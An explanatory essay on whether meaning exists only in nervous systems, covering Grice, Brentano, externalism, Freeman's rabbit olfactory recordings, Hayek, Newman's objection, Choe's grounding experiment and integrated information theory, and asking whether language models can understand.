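# Is meaning in the world or only in nervous systems, and can symbol-using machines understand?

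## What does it mean to ask where meaning is?

Words, warning signs and thoughts all mean something, but philosophers, linguists and neuroscientists have disagreed for more than a century about what meaning is and where it is found. According to the nervous-system view, meanings exist only in nervous systems, which build them from sensation and action, and objects, texts and symbols have no meaning in themselves. In *How and Why Brains Create Meaning from Sensory Information* (2004), the Berkeley neuroscientist Walter Freeman drew this conclusion from recordings of electrical activity in animals' brains. Opponents hold that meaning depends partly on things outside the head, such as what caused an internal state, what information an event carries, or what job evolution or learning selected a state to do.

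The disagreement matters for computers, which handle symbols but have no nervous system. It became more pressing in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and many people began to talk to a language model, a neural network trained to predict text. People use the word "meaning" for several things, and whether such a program means or understands anything depends on which kind of meaning is in question.

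### One fire, several kinds of meaning

Suppose a kitchen catches fire at night. Smoke drifts under the door of an upstairs bedroom, where a woman and her dog are asleep. She wakes, smells the smoke and thinks the house is on fire. She writes "fire" on a sheet of paper and holds it against the window for a neighbour to see. She also types into a chatbot on her phone that smoke is coming under the door, and it returns the sentence "Your house is on fire."

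The smoke means fire in the same sense that spots mean measles. The philosopher Paul Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called this natural meaning. His test is that nobody can say the spots meant measles and add that the patient did not have measles. The same is true of smoke. If the haze under the door came from a theatrical fog machine, it never meant fire, although the woman thought it did. Natural meaning therefore cannot be false. Freeman would not call this meaning, since he holds that a stimulus contains information but has no meaning in itself. To that extent the disagreement over smoke is verbal, because both sides accept that smoke goes with fire and differ over whether to call the connection meaning.

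The word "fire" on the paper at the window has a conventional meaning in English, whoever writes it. By writing it tonight, the woman also means that her house is burning and she needs help. An officer who shouts the same word to a row of soldiers means that they should shoot. In Grice's rough definition of speaker's meaning, as the publisher John Benjamins summarises it, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect an audience through the audience's recognition of that intention. Unlike smoke, a signal of this kind can be wrong. In Grice's example, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even when the conductor has miscounted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that Grice hoped to derive the conventional meaning of sentences from what speakers mean on particular occasions. If he was right, word meaning depends on the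 habits of a great many minds.

Reference is the relation between a word or internal state and the thing in the world that it picks out. It differs from what the logician Gottlob Frege called sense, which is the way the word presents that thing. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) uses Frege's own example: "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. Likewise, "the fire in my kitchen" and "whatever set off the alarm" may pick out the same fire, and the woman could know it under one description but not the other.

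Her thought has content: there is a way things must be for it to be correct. If the smoke came from a neighbour's bonfire, her thought that the house is on fire is false, yet it is still a thought about a house fire. An internal state that stands for something in this way, and can do so wrongly, is a representation. (Freeman uses that word differently, for the marks and sounds that people make to communicate, and so he can write that brains contain no representations.)

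The dog has no word for fire and may not think that the house is burning, but the smell matters to it. *Nonlinear Brain Dynamics and Intention According to Aquinas* (Freeman, 2008) takes a similar example from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, in which a sheep runs from a wolf because the wolf is an enemy, not because of its colour or shape. The psychologist James Gibson used the term "affordance" for what a thing offers an animal to do. A low window affords the woman escape, and in Kennington's example a chair affords rest to someone who has been standing all day.

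The nervous-system view is most plausible for this last kind of meaning, because things matter to a dog but not to smoke or paper. It is much less plausible for reference, which is a relation to something in the kitchen. Everyone agrees that the chatbot's sentence has a conventional meaning in English, as it would in a book, but people disagree about whether the chatbot refers to the house, whether any of its internal states has content, and whether anything matters to it.

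### Aboutness, and who supplies it

Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property of being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the modern discussion to Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that every mental phenomenon is directed towards an object and that no physical phenomenon is. He later noticed that this relation is odd, because a person can think of something that does not exist, whereas one thing can be larger than another only if both exist. The woman, for example, can be afraid of a fire that is not there.

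Freeman uses the word in an older sense, following Aquinas, for whom intention is a tending towards an end, as when a bird gathers straw because straw is useful for a nest. Intentionality in this sense belongs to an animal that pursues goals and learns from the results. Which sense we use affects what we conclude about machines. A chatbot with no body and no goals of its own lacks Freeman's intentionality almost by definition, but it takes further argument to settle whether its internal states are about anything, in Brentano's sense.

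If something is about something else, one can ask who made it so. The word on the paper is about fire because people write and read it that way. Without them it would be only a pattern of ink, so its meaning is derived. The woman's thought seems to need no reader to be about fire. Meaning is called intrinsic when a system's states have it whether or not an outsider interprets them. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave this contrast its best-known form as the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how symbols that a system handles only by their shape could have meaning for the system itself. He built on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who doesn't know Chinese answers Chinese messages by following rules.

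The word "intrinsic" can mislead here because it suggests "internal". Meaning can be intrinsic, in that no interpreter confers it, and still depend on the outside world. If the woman's thought is about fire partly because fires caused her to form the concept, then its content has an external source even though no external interpreter supplies it. Much of the case against the nervous-system view relies on this possibility.

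### Two disputes under one name

Internalists hold that what is inside a person fixes what she means or thinks, while externalists hold that her surroundings, community or history help to fix it. In *(Descriptive) Externalism in Semantics*, the philosopher Steven Gross separates two disagreements that people often merge under these labels.

One question is what a theory of language should describe. Descriptive externalists, in Gross's terms, want it to include relations between words and the world. For example, "fire" applies to fires, and "The house is on fire" is true if and only if the house is on fire. Descriptive internalists, among them Noam Chomsky, would limit the theory to how words activate or express concepts, and leave it to others to say whether concepts represent anything. Chomsky points to sentences such as "This book weighs two pounds and is a best-seller." The weight belongs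 to a single copy, but the best-seller is the work, which has many copies, so it is hard to find one object that "this book" refers to. Externalists can reply that speakers know how copies relate to works, and that a copy may count as a best-seller because the work is one. They can add that the same puzzle arises for thought, since a person can also think the thought that the sentence expresses.

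The other disagreement is about what makes a word have the meaning it has, a question Gross calls foundational. Suppose that "fire" does apply to fires. What makes that so? One answer, which goes back to David Lewis, is a convention among English speakers, which consists in a pattern in their attitudes and in what they expect of one another. The question is what having a meaning consists in, not what causes it. A molecule is a water molecule because of how its atoms are arranged, however they came to be arranged that way. Similarly, explaining how a child learned the word "fire", or how her brain changed as she learned it, does not yet settle what it consists in for her to mean fire by the word.

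Any answer to one of the two questions can be combined with any answer to the other. Hilary Putnam held that words refer to things in the world and that a speaker's natural and social environment helps to determine which things. Gabriel Segal agrees that words refer, but argues that the speaker's internal properties determine what they refer to, which makes him an externalist about description and an internalist about foundations. The reverse combination is coherent, though Gross finds hardly anyone who defends it. On that view, words would be mental structures that represent nothing, and the environment would help to determine which structures they are.

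Both questions also apply to thoughts and to the chatbot. Teleosemantics is one answer to the foundational question about mental states. On this view, a state means what evolution, learning or training selected it to carry information about. For the chatbot, the descriptive question is whether its word "fire" refers to fires, and the foundational question is whether the word gets its meaning from the chatbot's training, from the people who wrote its training text or from the woman reading her phone.

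### Three claims inside the nervous-system view

"Meaning is only in nervous systems" conflates claims about where meanings are, what produces them, and what kind of system can have them.

To explain where meaning is located, Freeman imagines two communicating brains, A and B. A has a thought and shapes some matter, such as ink or air, according to it. The shaped matter acts on B, and B constructs its own meaning. Freeman writes that the meanings are "located uniquely inside A and B and not between them". A third person who intercepts the message constructs another meaning. By this account, the woman, her neighbour and a passer-by who glances up at the window each have their own meaning, and the paper has none. Freeman also holds that a brain produces its meanings by acting towards a goal, sensing what follows and learning from it.

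He is less consistent about what kind of system can have meaning. He writes that meanings can exist only in brains, because each one expresses the whole history and experience of an individual. But he also writes that meaning exists only in brains "at present", and he discusses how engineers might design machines that create their own meaning. The second statement fits his reasons better, because a robot could also have a long individual history of acting and learning, and his appeal to history doesn't require living tissue.

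A person can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. Someone might agree that meanings are inside the systems that have them, and also think that a suitably built machine could be such a system. Someone else might think that only animals' states have meaning, but agree with Putnam that what those states mean depends on the animal's surroundings. Brains can also produce a meaning that no single brain contains. The convention about "fire" arose from the nervous systems of English speakers, but it is a pattern across millions of people.

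The claim about location is also ambiguous. A banknote is in a wallet, but most of what makes it money is elsewhere, in banks, laws and other people's willingness to accept it. Similarly, a thought may be in the head while something outside the head gives it its content. Recordings from the cortex can show where a state is, while thought experiments such as Putnam's Twin Earth, in which two people who are alike inside mean different things by the same word, are about what gives the state its content. The claim also presupposes that meanings are things with a location, which not everyone accepts. Donald Davidson, as Gross notes, did without meanings as entities. For someone who agrees with him, asking where the meaning of "fire" is is like asking where a marriage is, since the two spouses each have a location but the marriage is not a third object to be found somewhere.

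### How engineers train a language model

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers, together with rules for multiplying and adding them. A program first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers. Kennington uses an older method, which counted which words occur near each other, to explain why a list of numbers might capture anything about a word. In his example, "apricot" and "pineapple" both occur near "boil", "sugar" and "water", while "digital" and "information" occur near "data" and "function". The two fruits therefore get similar vectors, which differ from those of the other two words. Current models learn their vectors by prediction instead of counting. Most use a design called the transformer, introduced in 2017, which also combines the vectors of the tokens in a passage. As a result, the model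 encodes "fire" differently in a sentence about a kitchen than in one about a manager and his staff.

In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text such as "The kitchen is on" and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The training procedure then calculates a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. If that token was "fire" and the model had given it a probability of 0.02, the penalty is about 3.9 (using natural logarithms); at 0.5, it would be about 0.7. The procedure slightly adjusts all the model's parameters in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. When the finished model writes, it computes the probabilities for the next token, a program selects a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

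Developers then train the model further on feedback. People or automatic checks score its answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, list helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy among developers' standards. This stage changes what counts as success. In pre-training, the right continuation of a passage about smoke under a door is whatever the author wrote, even if the passage is from a ghost story and the author may have attributed the smoke to a ghost. When answers are scored for accuracy, the right one depends on what smoke under a door usually indicates.

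Vision-language models train on images as well as text. Vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, also train on the states of a robot's body and the sequences of movements it makes. An argument that depends on a model having trained only on text therefore does not apply to these models.

### Referring, understanding and being conscious

A system refers when its words or internal states pick out particular things. It understands when it grasps what words mean well enough to draw conclusions from them, notice mistakes and act accordingly. It is conscious when, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something "it is like" to be that system.

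Ordinary cases show that meaning, understanding and consciousness are distinct. A recorded voice that announces a fire in the kitchen refers to the kitchen, at least by derived meaning, but understands nothing. A newborn baby in pain is conscious, though it cannot yet understand a sentence. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that having internal states with content does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat intentionality and consciousness as separate problems, so that solving one would not automatically solve the other. Others, including Searle and Galen Strawson, hold that intentionality derives from consciousness. If they are right, nobody can establish that a chatbot's states are intrinsically about a fire without first settling whether the chatbot could be conscious.

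## Why would anyone hold that meanings exist only in brains?

Freeman came to the nervous-system view by studying how rabbits smell. He expected each odour to produce its own pattern of activity in a rabbit's brain. He and his colleagues eventually found such patterns, but the patterns changed when a rabbit learned something new, even though the odours were chemically the same. Freeman took this as evidence that brains make their own meanings rather than receive them from outside.

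### What the electrodes recorded

The olfactory bulb is the part of the brain that receives signals directly from the nose. Freeman and Skarda (1985), in *Spatial EEG Patterns, Non-linear Dynamics and Perception*, describe twelve years of attempts to find a trace of particular odours there. At first, they used ten fine wires inside the bulb, which recorded many neurons firing but no firing that corresponded to any odour. They then placed larger arrays on the bulb's surface and presented up to 24 odours to each animal. The animals often sniffed at the odours, but as long as the smells had no consequences for them, no odour changed the recordings consistently.

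The arrays did record a burst of rapid oscillation each time the animal breathed in, at 35 to 90 cycles a second in rabbits. A burst lasts about a tenth of a second. Every electrode records the same waveform but at different strengths, so an 8 × 8 grid of electrodes gives a map of 64 amplitudes for each burst. No two maps from a rabbit were identical, but each rabbit's maps were as easy to recognise as a signature.

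The researchers then released an odour near each of six rabbits for three seconds, and gave the rabbit a brief electric shock 2.5 seconds after the odour began. In the first session, the maps during the odour differed significantly from the maps just before it. By the third session this difference had disappeared, and the rabbit had settled into a new map. The same thing happened when the researchers introduced a second odour in the fourth session and a third in the seventh. In the tenth session they went back to the first odour, again with a shock, and another new map formed. In one rabbit, whose maps they plotted over four months, the first odour was sawdust, and reintroducing it did not bring back the earlier sawdust map. Odours without shocks produced no such changes, and neither did shocks that followed sights or sounds.

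By the third set of trials in this experiment, the maps for amyl acetate no longer differed significantly from those for plain air, as shown in plots from Freeman and Schneider's 1982 report that Skarda and Freeman later reprinted. The rabbits could plainly still smell the odour, so the settled maps did not capture whatever distinguished it from air. Freeman and Skarda concluded only that expectation and learning help to shape activity in the bulb.

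A later experiment did find maps that went with particular odours. Skarda and Freeman (1987), in *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, describe how five thirsty rabbits learned to lick at an odour that preceded water and only to sniff at one that did not. Each rabbit had 18 sessions in three stages. In the first, water followed odour A but not odour B. In the second, odour C replaced A. In the third, water still followed C, and A returned without water. The researchers used the maps to sort bursts into those with plain air, the rewarded odour or the unrewarded one. According to Freeman and Skarda's 1985 review, they were right 73 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent expected from guessing. In some sessions one rabbit did not respond differently to the two odours, and its maps from those sessions did not separate them either.

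That success rate excludes disorderly bursts, which the researchers discarded before sorting. These made up about 20 per cent of the bursts with plain air and 48 per cent of those with an odour. The effect that mattered most to Freeman was also small. When the link between odours and water changed, a rabbit's whole set of maps appeared to change too, but Skarda and Freeman put this change at only 7 per cent of the variation they found between sessions within a single stage.

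### From changing maps to private meanings

Freeman (1997), in *Three Centuries of Category Errors in Studies of the Neural Basis*, argues against the view, which he traces to Descartes, that the brain is a channel for something that flows in through the senses and out through the muscles. Descartes thought it was a fluid, and that a muscle shortened because the fluid filled it like a balloon. Physiologists then measured contracting muscles and found that they did not swell. Scientists replaced the fluid with nerve energy in the nineteenth century and with information in the twentieth, which neurons supposedly transmit, process and store as fixed patterns. Freeman thought this repeated the old mistake. He made the same criticism of Gibson's affordances, because Gibson held that what an object offers does not depend on what the perceiver needs at the time.

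The sawdust result counts against the idea that the bulb stores fixed patterns, because sawdust should have brought back any pattern stored for it. Skarda and Freeman instead proposed a mechanism based on attractors, a concept from the mathematics of dynamical systems. An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, that a system settles into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. In their model, learning strengthens the connections among a small group of neurons, perhaps 1 to 5 per cent of the total. When the rabbit next breathes in the odour, some of these neurons fire and set off the others, and the whole bulb settles into an attractor that learning has formed. An unfamiliar odour leads to irregular activity, which they call chaotic, and a new attractor can form from it if a reward or punishment follows. Skarda and Freeman admitted that the model needed several kinds of connection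 between neurons for which the evidence was indirect, disputed or missing.

Freeman makes the argument about meaning later, in a 2002 conference paper, *On communicating with semantic machines*. He starts from the observation that the brain's response to an odour changes when the odour's significance for the animal changes. He infers that the response does not represent the odour, and takes it to be the observable side of what the odour means to the animal. The odour selects which pattern of brain activity will form, but the animal's past dealings with the odour determine what that pattern is like. Each time an animal learns something, connections change throughout its forebrain, so he concludes that every pattern reflects the whole of the animal's experience. No two animals have had the same experience, so no two can have the same meaning. Once a pattern has formed, the brain discards the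 sensory information that triggered it. On this account, an animal can know only the hypotheses that its brain has constructed and that it has tested by acting.

If meaning arises this way, nothing outside a brain can have it, including the sign that passes between Freeman's two brains, A and B. Freeman describes conversation as a loop in which B answers A's sign with its own, which leads A to a new meaning. These signs carry information in the sense used by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who treated meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem of reproducing a message somewhere else. Freeman also quotes the poet Paul Valéry, who held that a text has no true meaning and that anyone can use it as he likes once it is published.

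### Could a new pattern carry an old meaning?

The inference from changing patterns to changing meanings is weak. A navy that changes its cipher every week can send the same order as a different string of letters each time, and a captain with the current key can still read it. Similarly, other parts of a rabbit's brain could adjust as the bulb changes, so that a new pattern has the same effect as the old one. The sawdust experiment may be an example. When sawdust came back, it signalled a shock, as it had the first time, but the pattern was new. If sawdust meant to the rabbit that a shock was coming, its meaning stayed the same while the pattern changed.

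Freeman could reply that sawdust did mean something new, because the rabbit had since learned to fear two other smells. But if every change in an animal's history changes all its meanings, then any change in the recorded pattern counts as a change of meaning, and we cannot use the recordings to test the theory.

Later work on mice makes this difficulty worse. Carl Schoonover and colleagues, in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (2021), recorded single neurons for weeks in the area that receives the bulb's output. On any one day they could tell from the neurons' activity which odour a mouse was smelling. But the responses drifted, and after 32 days a classifier trained on the first day's recordings did little better than chance. Teaching the mice to fear an odour did not stop the drift. If such patterns were meanings, the meaning of a smell would change almost completely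 within about a month, even though the smell still had the same consequences.

Drift may not explain the changes in the rabbits. Schoonover's team recorded single cells in the cortex, whereas Freeman's recorded the combined activity of large populations in the bulb. Freeman and Skarda also say that their maps stayed the same for months without conditioning. But the mice show that a brain's response to an odour can change for reasons unrelated to the odour's significance, so a changed response is poor evidence of a changed meaning.

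The recordings also do not show that brains lack representations. The researchers could tell from a rabbit's maps which odour it was smelling, much better than by guessing, so the maps carried information about odours. That alone does not make them representations, but it makes them reasonable candidates. The recordings do count against the narrower idea of symbols that stay the same whatever the context, which Skarda and Freeman take from the philosophy of computing. But in *Chaos, symbols, and connectionism* (1987), a commentary printed with their paper, the computer scientist John Barnden was not convinced that the findings seriously threatened the comparison between brains and digital computers. Some of Freeman's own collaborators also kept the word "representation". In *Freeman's Intentional Neurodynamics* (2017), Kozma and Noack write that the patterns can be viewed as representations,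 provided we think of them as flexible and short-lived.

The claim that each pattern expresses an animal's entire history goes further beyond the data. The electrodes covered about a fifth of the surface of one bulb, and the researchers analysed samples lasting 76 milliseconds. These recordings can show that something a rabbit learned has left a trace, but not that everything it learned has. Skarda and Freeman were more careful in 1987, when they put "meaning" in quotation marks and wrote that whatever meaning the patterns have belongs to the organisation of the whole brain, which they had not recorded.

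### Made in the brain, but about the world

Even if the rabbit's brain constructs the pattern, the pattern's meaning may depend partly on the world. In the experiments, one odour came to mean water because water followed it. If the researchers had swapped the bottles, the other odour would have come to mean water.

The world plays a large part in Freeman's own theory. He says that an animal's history of relations with a stimulus determines the pattern, and the stimulus is one side of those relations. Kozma and Noack describe his cycle of action and perception as closing through the environment, and conclude that the environment is part of the model. In the cycle, a goal forms in the brain, the animal acts, and its senses meet the results. The brain also signals to its sensory areas what to expect, a process Freeman calls reafference. Kozma and Noack give the example of a man who wants milk,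 reaches for a cup he believes holds milk, and is startled when he gets a mouthful of orange juice instead.

In Freeman's account of error, an animal's brain forms a hypothesis, the animal acts on it, and the result either fits or does not. This explains well how animals discover that they are wrong. But the man in the example was wrong before he drank, while his brain was still entirely ready for milk, because the cup held juice. His expectation was already about that cup, and it was correct only if the cup held milk. Freeman's theory describes how the expectation arose and how the man corrected it, but doesn't explain what made it an expectation about milk in that cup.

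### If every meaning is private

If no two people can have the same meaning, it is hard to see how they understand each other. A review of Freeman's book *How Brains Make up Their Minds* on Conscious Entities, a philosophy of mind website, called this a weak spot in the theory because it leaves each of us in a kind of solipsistic isolation.

Freeman's answer is that people act together. When communication succeeds, he writes, the meanings in two brains come briefly into harmony, which appears in cooperation such as dancing, walking in step or shaking hands. Kozma and Noack add an account from his book *Societies of Brains* of how this becomes possible. Brains can unlearn when groups of neurons that hold old habits of thought dissolve, and shared rituals such as singing in church then help to build new habits that the participants share. The proposal has some appeal because people who do things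 together for years come to understand each other better. It also fits the fact that children learn words while doing things with adults.

It is less clear what harmony between two meanings could be. Suppose two colleagues agree on a Tuesday to meet "next Friday". One means the Friday of that week and the other means the Friday after. They shake hands, and three days later one of them is sitting alone in a café. They had misunderstood each other since Tuesday, although they were cooperating well at the time. Freeman can say that a handshake is only a fallible sign of harmony, but then he needs to say what harmony itself is. It is unlikely to be a similarity between patterns in the two brains, since each rabbit had its own signature and Freeman insists that every brain's patterns are unique. The obvious answer is that the colleagues would have understood each other if both had meant the same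 day, which is something outside both their heads.

Mistakes about words cause a similar problem. Suppose a small girl sees a fox and calls it a dog. If "dog" means whatever her brain constructs when she uses it, she has made no mistake about the word. When her father corrects her, Freeman can describe the correction as another turn of the loop, which brings her use of the word closer to her father's. This explains how she comes to agree with other people. But she was wrong before anyone corrected her, and explaining why requires a standard that does not depend on her alone, such as the way English speakers use the word.

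### Do texts contain any meaning?

Freeman's claim about signs resembles recent arguments about language models. Some people who deny that these models understand say that texts contain no meaning, only shapes that readers interpret using what they know of the world. They argue that a program trained only on text learns how the shapes go together but has nothing to connect them to. People can hold this view without thinking that humans are special, and some of them accept that a machine with cameras and other sensors would be different.

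A thought experiment challenges the claim. Suppose that every book ever printed in English, with the pictures removed, reached people on another planet who were much like us but knew nothing of our languages or history. They would see about thirty basic shapes, in groups separated by spaces. They would work out our numerals from the page numbers and confirm the guess with tables of primes. In physics books they might recognise an inverse-square law, and from there work out the words for "planet" and "year". Some words would be much harder. It isn't obvious how they would identify "apple" if they had no apple trees, and they might struggle to tell a children's story from a history.

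If these readers could work out even what "planet" means, Valéry's remark is too strong. Freeman could say, correctly, that they construct every meaning in their own brains. But they would construct roughly the meanings that English speakers gave the words, because the books would have limited which readings worked. As Freeman says, a text without any reader means nothing to anyone, but it can still rule out most of the ways a reader might take it.

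### A machine that makes its own meanings

Freeman's reasons do not require living tissue, and his comparison of a brain with a thermostat suggests what a machine would need. He writes that both act on the difference between what they detect and what they are set to expect. But the thermostat has little history and cannot learn or choose its own temperature setting. He does not count the thermostat's behaviour, or a plant's turning towards light, as intentionality. An engineer could try to build each of the things the thermostat lacks.

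Freeman's own attempt was a family of artificial networks called K sets, after the scientist Aharon Katchalsky. The smallest, K0, represents a population of similar neurons. Its activity *x* follows the linear equation *x*″ + (*a* + *b*)*x*′ + *abx* = *ab*·*I*(*t*), where *I*(*t*) is the input. After a brief pulse of input, the activity rises and then dies away, at rates *a* and *b* that Freeman chose to match recordings from real tissue. A curve then limits the output, because real neurons can only fire so fast. Learning changes the strength of the connections between sets.

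The larger sets come from joining smaller ones:

| Set | How it is built | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| KI | Two K0 sets of the same kind, which excite each other or inhibit each other | Settle at a steady level of activity |
| KII | An excitatory KI set and an inhibitory one, joined in a loop | Oscillate regularly |
| KIII | Three KII sets, joined with delays | Produce chaotic activity like that of the olfactory system |
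| KIV | Several KIII sets, joined together | Support simple goal-directed behaviour, according to Freeman |

Freeman thought that digital hardware might be enough to imitate the sensory cortex, if engineers could solve some numerical problems. As a next step, he suggested using a KIII network as the eyes and ears of an ordinary computer, to help it deal with a world too complex for it to handle directly. This separates him from Searle, who denies that a simulation of a brain would have the brain's power to produce a mind. On Freeman's account, the objection to a language model is that it has no history of pursuing its own goals, acting on its surroundings and learning from what happened.

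Kozma and Noack report that a KIV network, a type of K set, has since successfully steered a prototype of a NASA planetary rover. This is evidence that the network can control a vehicle, but it isn't enough to show that the terrain means anything to the rover. By the standard Freeman applied to the thermostat, the rover would at least have to set its own goals.

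## Can relations among sensations fix what a brain state means?

Freeman described how patterns form in a brain but did not explain why a pattern has one meaning rather than another. One possible explanation is that a brain state gets its meaning from its relations to the brain's other states. If so, meaning would depend only on what is inside the nervous system. This idea works better for the character of sensations, such as how red looks, than for what thoughts refer to.

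### Hayek's network of sensations

The economist Friedrich Hayek proposed a theory of this kind in *The Sensory Order* (1952), which grew out of an essay he wrote as a student in 1920. He started from the fact that the senses do not sort things as physics does. A mixture of red and green light can look the same as pure yellow light, and the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one. Yet nerve impulses are much alike whether they come from the tongue or the ear. Hayek concluded that an impulse is a sweet taste or a loud sound because of its place in a network, which depends on the other impulses it helps to set off. Impulses with exactly the same effects would give the same sensation, and those with many effects in common would give similar ones. Connections form between impulses that often occur together, so the network comes to reflect the past experience of the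 animal and its species.

According to this theory, the taste of a lemon consists entirely in how it resembles and differs from other sensations. Hayek thought there was no further question about what a sensation is like in itself. The theory fits the way people describe an unfamiliar taste, by comparing it with familiar ones. But they might do so because words can convey only comparisons, even if the taste also has a character of its own.

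### Matching sensations to labels

Suppose a researcher finds four states in someone's brain and knows that they are the sensations of red, yellow, green and blue, but not which is which. She measures how similar the states are and finds that they form a square, with neighbouring corners 1 unit apart and opposite corners √2 (about 1.41) units apart. She also knows from what people say about colours that red is opposite green and yellow is opposite blue.

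She can match four labels to four states in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. To preserve the distances, she has to keep opposite colours at opposite corners. She can put "red" at any of the four corners, which settles where "green" goes, and then "yellow" at either of the two remaining corners, which settles "blue". That leaves 4 × 2 = 8 matchings, and she can't use the similarities to choose among them. Two of the eight differ only in having red and green swapped, so a person whose reds and greens were swapped would have exactly the same pattern of similarities.

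Now she finds a fifth state, the sensation of a brick colour. It is 0.36 from red, 0.73 from yellow, 0.85 from blue and 1.06 from green. There are now 120 ways to match five labels to five states, but only one preserves every distance. The brick state is the only one with no other state 1.41 units away, so she can identify it first. The other four are each at a different distance from it, so she can then identify them too. If the brick state lay on a diagonal of the square, or on a line midway between two opposite sides, two matchings would preserve every distance, and if it lay at the centre, all eight would.

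Human colour experience does seem irregular. A dark yellow looks brown, while a dark blue still looks blue. Hayek's relations might therefore be enough to tell our sensations apart. Researchers rely on similar reasoning when they compare the similarities among words in a text-trained model with the similarities people report.

But the researcher knew from the start that the five states were sensations of colour. If five villages happened to lie at the same relative distances from one another, she could match the states to the villages just as well, and again in only one way. She can use the irregularity to work out which state would go with which village if the states were about villages, but not to work out whether they are about villages or colours.

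### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general difficulty in 1928, in an article on Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. Russell had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world, meaning the pattern of relations among the things that cause our perceptions. Newman replied that this amounts to knowing almost nothing, because any collection with enough things in it has every possible structure for that number of things.

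We could name five spoons in a drawer Red, Yellow, Green, Blue and Brick, and write down for each pair the distance between the corresponding colour states. In logic, a relation is just a list of which things go with which, so this list defines a relation among the spoons. It has exactly the structure of the five colours, although it isn't distance or similarity and nobody would notice it by looking in the drawer. So if we claim only that some relation with this structure holds among certain things, we say nothing about them except how many there are. Newman made this objection to Russell, who wrote to him to admit that it was right.

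If a brain state's meaning were its place in a structure of unspecified relations, the spoons would have the same meanings as the colour states. A similar problem affects the idea that a system's meaning comes from the program it runs. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Shannon information and integrated information*, note that an observer could map any program onto almost any physical system by choosing a suitable encoding of inputs and outputs.

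The usual reply is that only some relations count, such as causal ones, or those that David Lewis called natural because they mark real similarities in the world. Hayek's relations are causal, since each consists in one impulse setting off another. Stimulating one neuron changes what others do, whereas moving one of the spoons would not affect the rest. This reply answers the spoon example, because it takes an experiment to find out whether five things affect one another in a particular pattern. But accepting it also means accepting Newman's main point, that structure alone is not enough and we have to say which relations have it.

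The reply does not rule out the villages. If flu spreads faster between villages that are closer together, the villages also have a causal structure, and it might match the one among the brain states. The causal relations among the states would then fit flu in the villages as well as they fit colours. A connection to something outside the brain, such as the fact that red things usually cause one of the states, would favour colours. Conceptual-role accounts of language models, which explain a word's meaning by its links to other words, face the same difficulty.

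### Learning what a signal means by moving

A brain might be able to use such a connection without seeing the world from outside. In *Meaning vs. Information, Prediction vs. Memory, and Question vs. Answer*, the computer scientist Choe (2019) imagines a person in a dark room who can see only four light bulbs. Each bulb lights up when a camera outside points at a line of a certain orientation (0°, 45°, 90° or 135°). The bulbs stand for neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, and the person stands for the areas that receive their signals. The person seems to have no way to work out what the bulbs mean, but if that were true, the later visual areas couldn't interpret their signals either, and we would be blind.

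The relations among the bulbs would not be enough to show which orientation each bulb stands for. A line turned through 180° is the same line, so 135° is as close to 0° as 45° is, and the four orientations are related like the corners of a square. Even someone who knew which bulbs stood for similar orientations could still match the bulbs to the orientations in eight ways.

Choe's solution is to give the person a joystick that moves the camera. Suppose the camera points at a long 45° line and the second bulb is lit. If she pushes the joystick in most directions, the camera leaves the line and the bulb goes out, but if she pushes it towards 45° or 225°, the camera moves along the line and the bulb stays on. The direction of movement that keeps the bulb lit is the orientation the bulb stands for. Choe reports that his laboratory used this principle to train a simple simulated agent, rewarding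 it when its movements left its internal state unchanged.

Choe concludes that the meaning can remain intrinsic to the system. This is right in that no outside interpreter has to tell the person what the bulbs mean, but some of what fixes the meaning may still be outside the room. If an engineer rewired the joystick so that pushing it right moved the camera up, the person would have the same experience of pushing right and seeing a bulb stay lit, but the line outside would be vertical instead of horizontal. So what she has learned about the line depends on which way the camera actually moves.

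Choe's method also suits orientation unusually well, because a line and a movement can have the same direction. It is harder to think of a movement that matches a sour taste, let alone the planet Venus. An animal can learn by acting that sour fruit is unripe, but it does so by learning what tends to go with the taste, which is a different method.

### "The feeling is the meaning"

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues avoid the problem of the villages by denying that a state has to be about anything outside the brain to have meaning. Their integrated information theory (IIT) is mainly a theory of consciousness. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi apply it to an example in which Alice sees that her house is on fire, worries about her cat and texts Bob. They argue that the meaning of her experience is how it feels to her ("the feeling is the meaning"), and that it would be the same if she had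 dreamed the fire.

Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, who set out version 4.0 of the theory, begin with properties that they take to be true of every experience, which they call axioms. From these they infer postulates, the properties that a physical system must have to support an experience. The first is that the system exists, which in IIT means that its parts can affect things and be affected by them. The other five also mark the difference between integrated information and information in Shannon's sense:

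| Postulate | Every experience | The physical system must | Shannon information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | Exists for the person who has it | Have causes and effects within itself | Can relate any source to any receiver |
| Information | Is this experience and not another | Pick out a specific cause and effect by its present state | Is an average over possible messages |
| Integration | Is a single whole | Do something that its separate parts do not | Adds up across independent channels |
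| Exclusion | Has definite limits | Have a definite boundary, where integration is greatest | Never decreases when more units join |
| Composition | Has parts that relate to one another | Contain groups of units whose causes and effects overlap | Is a number of bits, without internal structure |

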